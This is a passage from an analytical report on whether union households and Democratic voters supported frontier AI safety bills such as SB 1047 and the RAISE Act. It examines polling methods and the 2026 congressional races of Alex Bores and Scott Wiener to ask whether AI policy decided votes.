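Siena's June 2026 poll allows a test of the method because it reports results by party and for union households on the same questions. The estimates below again assume a mix of 50, 25 and 25 percent. Except for the vote for governor, each figure is the share who thought a measure was good for New York.

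| Siena question | Democrats | Independents and others | Republicans | Estimate for union households | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would vote for Hochul | 78 | 41 | 12 | 52 | 56 |
| Right to sue officials who violate the Constitution | 81 | 66 | 55 | 71 | 70 |
| Right to public education regardless of immigration status | 86 | 65 | 42 | 70 | 63 |
| One-year moratorium on data-centre permits | 53 | 40 | 40 | 47 | 58 |

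The margin of error on the measured figures is about 7 points. The method's estimates were good for the right to sue and acceptable for the vote for governor. Its estimate for education was 7 points too high, which is at the edge of what chance could produce, and its estimate for data centres was about 11 points too low. No other party mix could have corrected the data-centre estimate, since even a group made up entirely of Democrats would have come out at 53 percent.

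The party figures on data centres were unusually close together, and a Siena pollster told WSHU (2026) that the question had not produced the typical partisan divide. Party is least useful for predicting answers to questions like this. Frontier AI bills divided Californians by party more than the moratorium divided New Yorkers, so the method might do better on SB 1047. But the errors in the table go in both directions, and the direction of the error on a new question can't be known beforehand. An error of up to 11 points either way would put union households' support for SB 1047 anywhere from 48 to 70 percent.

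The same arithmetic applies to preemption, with the same weakness. In the November 2025 poll by the Institute for Family Studies, 70 percent of Harris voters and 43 percent of Trump voters opposed using a military spending bill to block state AI laws. Among union members in the Harvard survey who chose either candidate, about 63 percent chose Harris. If these members held the same views as other voters for the same candidate, 60 percent of them would have opposed the measure. That estimate is compatible with the AFL-CIO's position, but nobody asked union members about the measure.

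### Which claims have support

Most union households would probably have supported SB 1047, even if YouGov's wording inflated the 78 percent support it found among them. In California, total support was 15 points lower on the question AIPI wrote with a critic than on Binder's question, which resembled YouGov's. A drop of that size would leave support among union households at 63 percent, still a majority after allowing for their margin of error of about 7 points. This is an inference about union households nationally, and it assumes that the difference measured in California applies to them.

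There is no evidence that union households supported the bill more strongly than other households did, and the only direct comparison found no difference. The result on data centres does not show that union families are especially worried about AI. Data centres can raise electricity bills, so someone can want fewer of them without having any opinion on how OpenAI tests its models.

Claims about union members are weaker still. Newsom vetoed a bill SEIU California wanted, and Polis backed a moratorium the AFL-CIO opposed, but saying that either man defied union members would require a poll of those members. The AFL-CIO's large sample shows that such a poll is practical, and adding a question about safety rules for AI developers would have cost the federation little.

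When Newsom and Hochul decided on their states' frontier AI bills, neither appears to have had a published poll of what union households in the state thought of the bill. If they worried about labor's reaction, they would have had to rely on what union leaders told them or on their own guess about the members.

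## Whether AI bills decided votes: salience and two congressional races

A Democratic politician who opposes a popular AI bill loses a person's vote over it only if that voter wants the bill, knows what the politician did about it, cares enough about AI to put it ahead of her other reasons for voting, and has an acceptable candidate who would have acted differently. Issue polls measure only whether voters want the bill.

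Two state legislators who wrote frontier AI bills ran for Congress in heavily Democratic districts in 2026. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, lost his primary. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in San Francisco. Their main opponents also wanted to regulate AI.

### From support to votes

In the poll that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball, 68 percent of California Democrats supported SB 1047. Suppose a quarter of those supporters knew that their legislator had voted against the bill, and one in twenty of that quarter would switch their vote because of it. The legislator would lose

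0.68 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0085,

or less than 1 percent of Democratic voters. The two smaller numbers are invented, but they have to be much larger before the loss becomes dangerous. If half the supporters knew and 15 percent of them would switch, the loss would be about 5 points. If the other candidate had also opposed the bill, nobody would have a reason to switch over it.

Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found a similar pattern in the American states. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), they estimated public support in each state for 39 policies, on subjects from abortion to education. States were more likely to have a policy where it was more popular. But policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, and more often on salient issues. It is therefore common for a state's policy to differ from majority opinion on an obscure subject.

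Politicians also misjudge what voters want. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 politicians running for state legislatures to estimate opinion in their districts on nine issues. Politicians in both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans overestimated it more. Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians may get a false impression from the people who contact them. A legislator who heard about SB 1047 mainly from start-up founders could have made the same mistake. This explanation is less convincing for Newsom and Hochul, because campaigners had worked to publicise favourable polls before each of them decided.

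Accurate information about constituents' opinions can change how legislators vote. Before a special session of New Mexico's legislature in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 residents about spending proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), they report that these members were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. Because the members were chosen at random, the difference can be attributed to the information.

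The AI polls gave politicians weaker information than Butler and Nickerson did. Butler and Nickerson were academics with no stake in the proposals, and they gave each legislator results from his or her own district. Most sponsors of the SB 1047 polls wanted the bill passed, and they published statewide figures. An Assembly member from Bakersfield could doubt that the question was fair and that the result applied to Bakersfield.

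A politician also has reason to doubt that a big lead in an issue poll would last through a campaign. In September 2012, a University of Southern California and *Los Angeles Times* poll found that Californians favoured Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically modified food, by 61 percent to 25. AIPI and Ball found a similar margin for SB 1047, 62 to 25. Opponents of Proposition 37, led by food and agricultural companies, then spent about $46 million, roughly five times as much as supporters, and 51 percent of voters rejected the measure in November.

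We can't tell from one ballot measure how far support usually falls, and support for some measures falls less. National polls regularly find that more than 80 percent of Americans support background checks on gun buyers. When states put versions of the idea on the ballot, it won 59 percent in Washington in 2014, a bare majority in Nevada in 2016 and 48 percent in Maine the same year. These gaps are a reason not to treat an 84 percent poll result like Beacon's as a forecast of the vote. Even so, Democratic support for SB 1047 started high enough that a majority of Democrats might still have backed the bill after an expensive campaign against it.

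In these ballot measures, people voted directly on the policy. In an election between candidates, voters also weigh everything else they know about the candidates, so the policy's effect should be even smaller.

### How much AI mattered to voters

AI was a low but fast-growing priority for voters at the start of 2026. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, from Democratic analyst David Shor's firm Blue Rose Research, ranks it 29th in importance among 39 issues but finds that it gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. The sample included more than 6,000 people, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

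The ranking covers voters in general, so AI may have ranked higher or lower among Democrats. A rank also doesn't show how far apart the issues were. AI could rank 29th and still decide the votes of a few percent of people, enough to matter in a close primary.

Voters were concerned about AI even though they gave it low priority. When Blue Rose interviewed 6,594 people on 11 March, 79 percent were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. An NBC News poll the same month found that 57 percent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, according to Rogelberg. People can hold both opinions and still base their votes on rent or health care.

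The concern about jobs also has little to do with frontier AI bills. When Blue Rose asked what the government's priority should be in managing AI, 67 percent of Kamala Harris's voters chose help for workers who lose their jobs, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and 15 percent chose incentives for companies to keep innovating. The firm warned that too many conversations about AI were about "policy specifics, timelines, regulation", which voters felt missed the point. SB 53's reporting deadlines are a good example of such specifics. If AI becomes more important to voters because they fear for their jobs, a politician's record on SB 53 may still matter no more than before.

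Some experimental evidence suggests that AI as an issue can move votes. Blue Rose combined the results of in-survey experiments on more than 1,000 political videos, made between January 2025 and March 2026. Videos with a populist message about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The firm's example of such a message promised a guaranteed job, health care and protection from losing one's home, paid for by corporations and billionaires. But the firm measured the effect within the survey, before viewers could forget the video or see a reply to it. The results suggest that Democrats can win votes by promising to protect people from AI's economic effects. The experiments did not estimate how much support a Democrat would lose by voting against a safety bill.

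Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg in June that he was not convinced AI was "a top priority for voters". His group had opposed SB 53 and would benefit if politicians believed him, but the Blue Rose ranking supports his view. AI's salience changed little during the midterm campaign. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue.

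Bores' and Wiener's races were exceptions because AI was prominent in both. If Democratic voters were going to reward or punish a candidate over a frontier AI bill in 2026, these races were likely places for it.

### New York's 12th district

The 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan, and the winner of its Democratic primary is almost certain to go to Congress. Jerry Nadler, who had served since 1992, retired and endorsed Micah Lasher, a member of the state Assembly who once worked for him. Lasher won the primary on 23 June with about 39 percent of the vote. Bores had about 35 percent, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third.

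The New York primary in which Lasher beat Bores was a poor test of where Democratic voters stood on AI, although NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that many people had expected it to be a good one. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. He also supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, and after winning he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. When a writer for *The New Yorker* asked Bores where he and Lasher disagreed on policy, Bores could not name anything.

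Together, Bores and Lasher won nearly three-quarters of the vote. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act and Lasher had supported it, so a voter who cared only about the act could have chosen either man. Bores' defeat therefore should not be read as a rejection of the act, but the combined vote should not be read as a landslide for it either.

Bores tried to make AI the issue that separated him from his rivals. He argued that because the industry was spending against him, a vote for anyone else was a vote for unregulated AI. His rivals pointed to his own backers, who included a group funded by Anthropic and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. The argument about AI was therefore partly about whose money a candidate should accept.

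Most of this money went through super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, the committee that had started advertising against Bores in December 2025, has funding from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, which Anthropic funds, was on the other side. Published totals differ:

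| Outside spending | Rogelberg | NOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| For Bores | $19 million | $13 million |
| Against Bores | $8 million | $8 million |
| For Lasher, from Michael Bloomberg or a group he backed | $10 million | $10 million |

The $6 million difference probably exists because Rogelberg counts all the committees that wanted AI safety rules, whereas NOTUS counts only Public First's network.

By either count, AI groups spent more to help Bores than to defeat him. With Bloomberg's money included, Bores's side had $19 million against $18 million by the higher count, and $13 million against $18 million by the lower one. It is therefore hard to argue that industry spending alone defeated him. Lasher also had the support of Nadler and Hochul and a base on the Upper West Side, and Rogelberg describes him as the expected winner.

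Leading the Future may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the committee got involved. Calvin credited the backlash with bringing Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". The attacks did make Bores better known, but he also had millions of dollars in friendly advertising, and most candidates in a crowded race start in single digits. Calvin's organisation wants politicians to believe that taking on the industry is safe, much as Kovacevich's group wants them to believe that voters don't care.

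AI might still have affected the result. Suppose a tenth of voters chose mainly on AI, and 70 percent of them preferred Bores to Lasher. They would have added

0.10 × (70 − 30) = 4 points

to Bores' total relative to Lasher's, so without AI he would have lost by about 8 points instead of 4. If the attacks on his donors had turned the same group against him by 70 to 30, AI would account for his whole defeat. To choose between these stories, a pollster would have had to ask people who voted in the primary what decided their vote. There appears to be no published survey that did.

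The state AFL-CIO, New York City's Central Labor Council and the city's teachers' union all endorsed Bores, so his AI law did not keep their leaders from supporting him. These endorsements, like union leaders' positions on the bills, don't show how union members voted.

### California's 11th district

San Francisco's November election was between two Democrats because in California all candidates run in one primary and the top two go on to the general election, whatever their party. In June Wiener won 40.7 percent and Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, won 29.7 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Two Democratic candidates running in the general election* (2026). Saikat Chakrabarti, a wealthy progressive, came third with 17.9 percent and later endorsed Chan.

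Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, also endorsed Chan. Axios' *Nancy Pelosi backs Connie Chan in high-stakes congressional race* (2026) described her support as potentially decisive in the primary because it could bring traditional Democratic voters to a candidate with less money than her rivals. Chan conceded the day after the November election, when Wiener led 55.5 percent to 44.5 percent (97,876 votes to 78,594) with an estimated 57 percent of votes counted, according to Lopez's *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi* (2026). CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) projected Wiener as the winner.

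This result does not show what voters thought of SB 1047, because neither candidate agreed with Pelosi, the bill's most famous Democratic critic, about it. Wiener, the bill's author, had beaten Pelosi's choice, Chan, but Chan did not run as a critic of AI regulation. *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) reports that the two disagreed about how to do so. In their first debate, on 1 October, both said that companies should not be left to regulate themselves.

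AI was still a central subject of that debate, according to *Two progressives, one congressional seat* (Miller, 2026). Wiener said other states had copied SB 53 and accused Chan of having "never lifted a finger for AI safety regulation". Chan pointed to a 2024 city law, written by her former boss Aaron Peskin, that barred landlords from using AI to set rents. By August 2026, the city had not enforced it against anyone.

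Chan's stronger argument was about Wiener's donors. *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Public First Action put another $3 million behind him in October. At the second debate, Chan used the group's millions to question his independence, according to *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate* (Zhou, 2026). Wiener had written the country's best-known AI safety bills but had to defend himself against the charge of being too close to an AI company, so a voter who wanted strict regulation could have believed either candidate.

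Wiener had far more money behind him than Chan, with at least $18 million in spending to back him and $5 million to back her (Zhou and Gilman, 2026, *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*). Chan raised more than Wiener from July to September, but he kept a $3 million lead in overall fundraising (Gilman and Zhou, 2026, *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant*). Mission Local reported that technology executives had also provided much of the funding for a political committee that supported him.

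The autumn debate about AI had no visible effect on the gap between the candidates. Wiener led by 11 points in the June primary and by 11 when Chan conceded. The other ten candidates had won nearly 30 percent in June, and the two finalists split that share evenly. The exact match is partly luck, because more people vote in November than in June and the count was incomplete. But KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) also describes Wiener's lead in the polls as steady throughout.

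The clearest policy difference was over housing. Wiener was known for laws to get more of it built, while Chan put more weight on consulting residents and protecting them from the effects of rapid change. Politico, as cited by Ballotpedia, described Wiener as the more moderate candidate and Chan as the more progressive one. That difference, along with Wiener's experience and money, explains the result well enough without SB 1047. AI did come up in door-to-door canvassing, though, and Pho reports that canvassers were learning how to answer voters' questions about it, which would have been unusual in most districts.

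Most of organised labor supported Chan, with endorsements from the city's Labor Council, the state labor federation and the main teachers' union. SEIU endorsed both candidates before choosing her alone, according to Mission Local (2026). Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. SEIU California had backed both bills and the state federation had backed SB 53, but neither organisation supported him alone. A member of an SEIU local's political committee attributed the choice of Chan to her record on union rights, housing, tenants, public services and taxing billionaires.

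Wiener had union support too. 48 Hills, a progressive local news site, lists unions of carpenters, laborers, operating engineers, food workers and janitors among his backers. Mission Local (2026) reported that the National Union of Healthcare Workers endorsed him partly because of his laws on mental health care. The farmworkers' leader Dolores Huerta joined his campaign in the summer.

The main labor federations supported a candidate who had written a frontier AI bill in Manhattan and opposed another who had written one in San Francisco. The San Francisco unions cited their members' work and the cost of living. If a candidate's position on frontier AI did not decide endorsements even among organisations that had lobbied for the bills, it probably decided few of their members' votes.

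### Did any opponent of the bills pay for it?

Several Democrats who had opposed SB 1047 were on the ballot in California in 2026, and voters sent all of them to Congress:

| Democrat | Position on AI bills | Opponent in November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacqui Irwin | Voted against SB 1047 on the Assembly floor, later for SB 53 | Republican | Won an open seat |
| Luz Rivas | Voted against SB 1047 in the Assembly | Democrat | Re-elected |
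| Lofgren, Khanna, Bera, Barragán and Correa | Asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 | Republicans | Re-elected |
| Scott Peters | Asked for the veto, and co-wrote the 2026 preemption draft | Republican | Re-elected |

Most of these results are weak evidence of whether AI bills decided votes, because the only alternative in November was a Republican. The June primaries gave voters a wider choice, and none of the eight lost there either. But the primaries came nearly two years after the veto, and an angry voter would have had to remember the issue and have a challenger who promised something different.

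Rivas' race is the most useful because voters could have rejected her and still elected a Democrat, Angélica Dueñas, but they re-elected Rivas. Few of them can have known about one vote she cast in the Assembly in August 2024, so her victory shows that the vote did not ruin her career but doesn't show that her constituents approved of it.

Seven Democratic members of Congress from California faced another Democrat in November, and two of them, Mike Thompson and Jimmy Gomez, lost. Neither had signed the letter against SB 1047. Voters were therefore willing to replace a Democratic incumbent with another Democrat, but there is no sign that any of them did so over a frontier AI bill.

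The advertising aimed at Lori Trahan in the summer of 2026 was the closest thing to a campaign against a Democrat for supporting preemption. The ads did not promote a rival or visibly harm her standing in the party.

Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, won re-election over a Democrat in November, even though 56 percent of respondents in the May poll of his California district had opposed his efforts to weaken state AI laws. Some of that 56 percent must have been Republicans who disagreed with him about AI but voted for him anyway, or people who didn't vote.

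Candidates who supported AI regulation faced much more organised opposition. Leading the Future had raised over $100 million by June and taken part in nearly 30 races, according to Axios. But a candidate could still support regulation and win. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked the industry's political spending and won his state Senate primary on the day Bores lost. Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic".

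Kovacevich told Rogelberg that both sides were spending partly to signal to other politicians. He said Leading the Future was warning them that it would target anyone who pushed for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First Action was promising to support those who led the push. Neither message was a threat to Democrats who quietly voted against a bill or weakened it. If he is right, a cautious Democrat had more to fear from writing a strong bill than from opposing one, regardless of voter polling.

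That could change before the next presidential primaries. In a resolution passed at the AFL-CIO's convention in June 2026, unions told elected leaders that they could stand with large technology companies or with working people, but not both. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, called an AI executive order from Newsom "not helpful" because it ordered more research instead of action. Axios also reported that some governors considering a run in 2028 had gone from welcoming AI projects to calling for regulation, as polls showed voters becoming more anxious.

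These governors acted before any Democrat had lost an election over AI, so some may have been responding to what they expected voters to do. But the unions' demands were mostly about surveillance, discrimination and jobs, and a governor could meet them without changing the rules for frontier developers. If Newsom runs, Democratic voters will be able to choose for the first time between the governor who vetoed SB 1047 and other Democrats.
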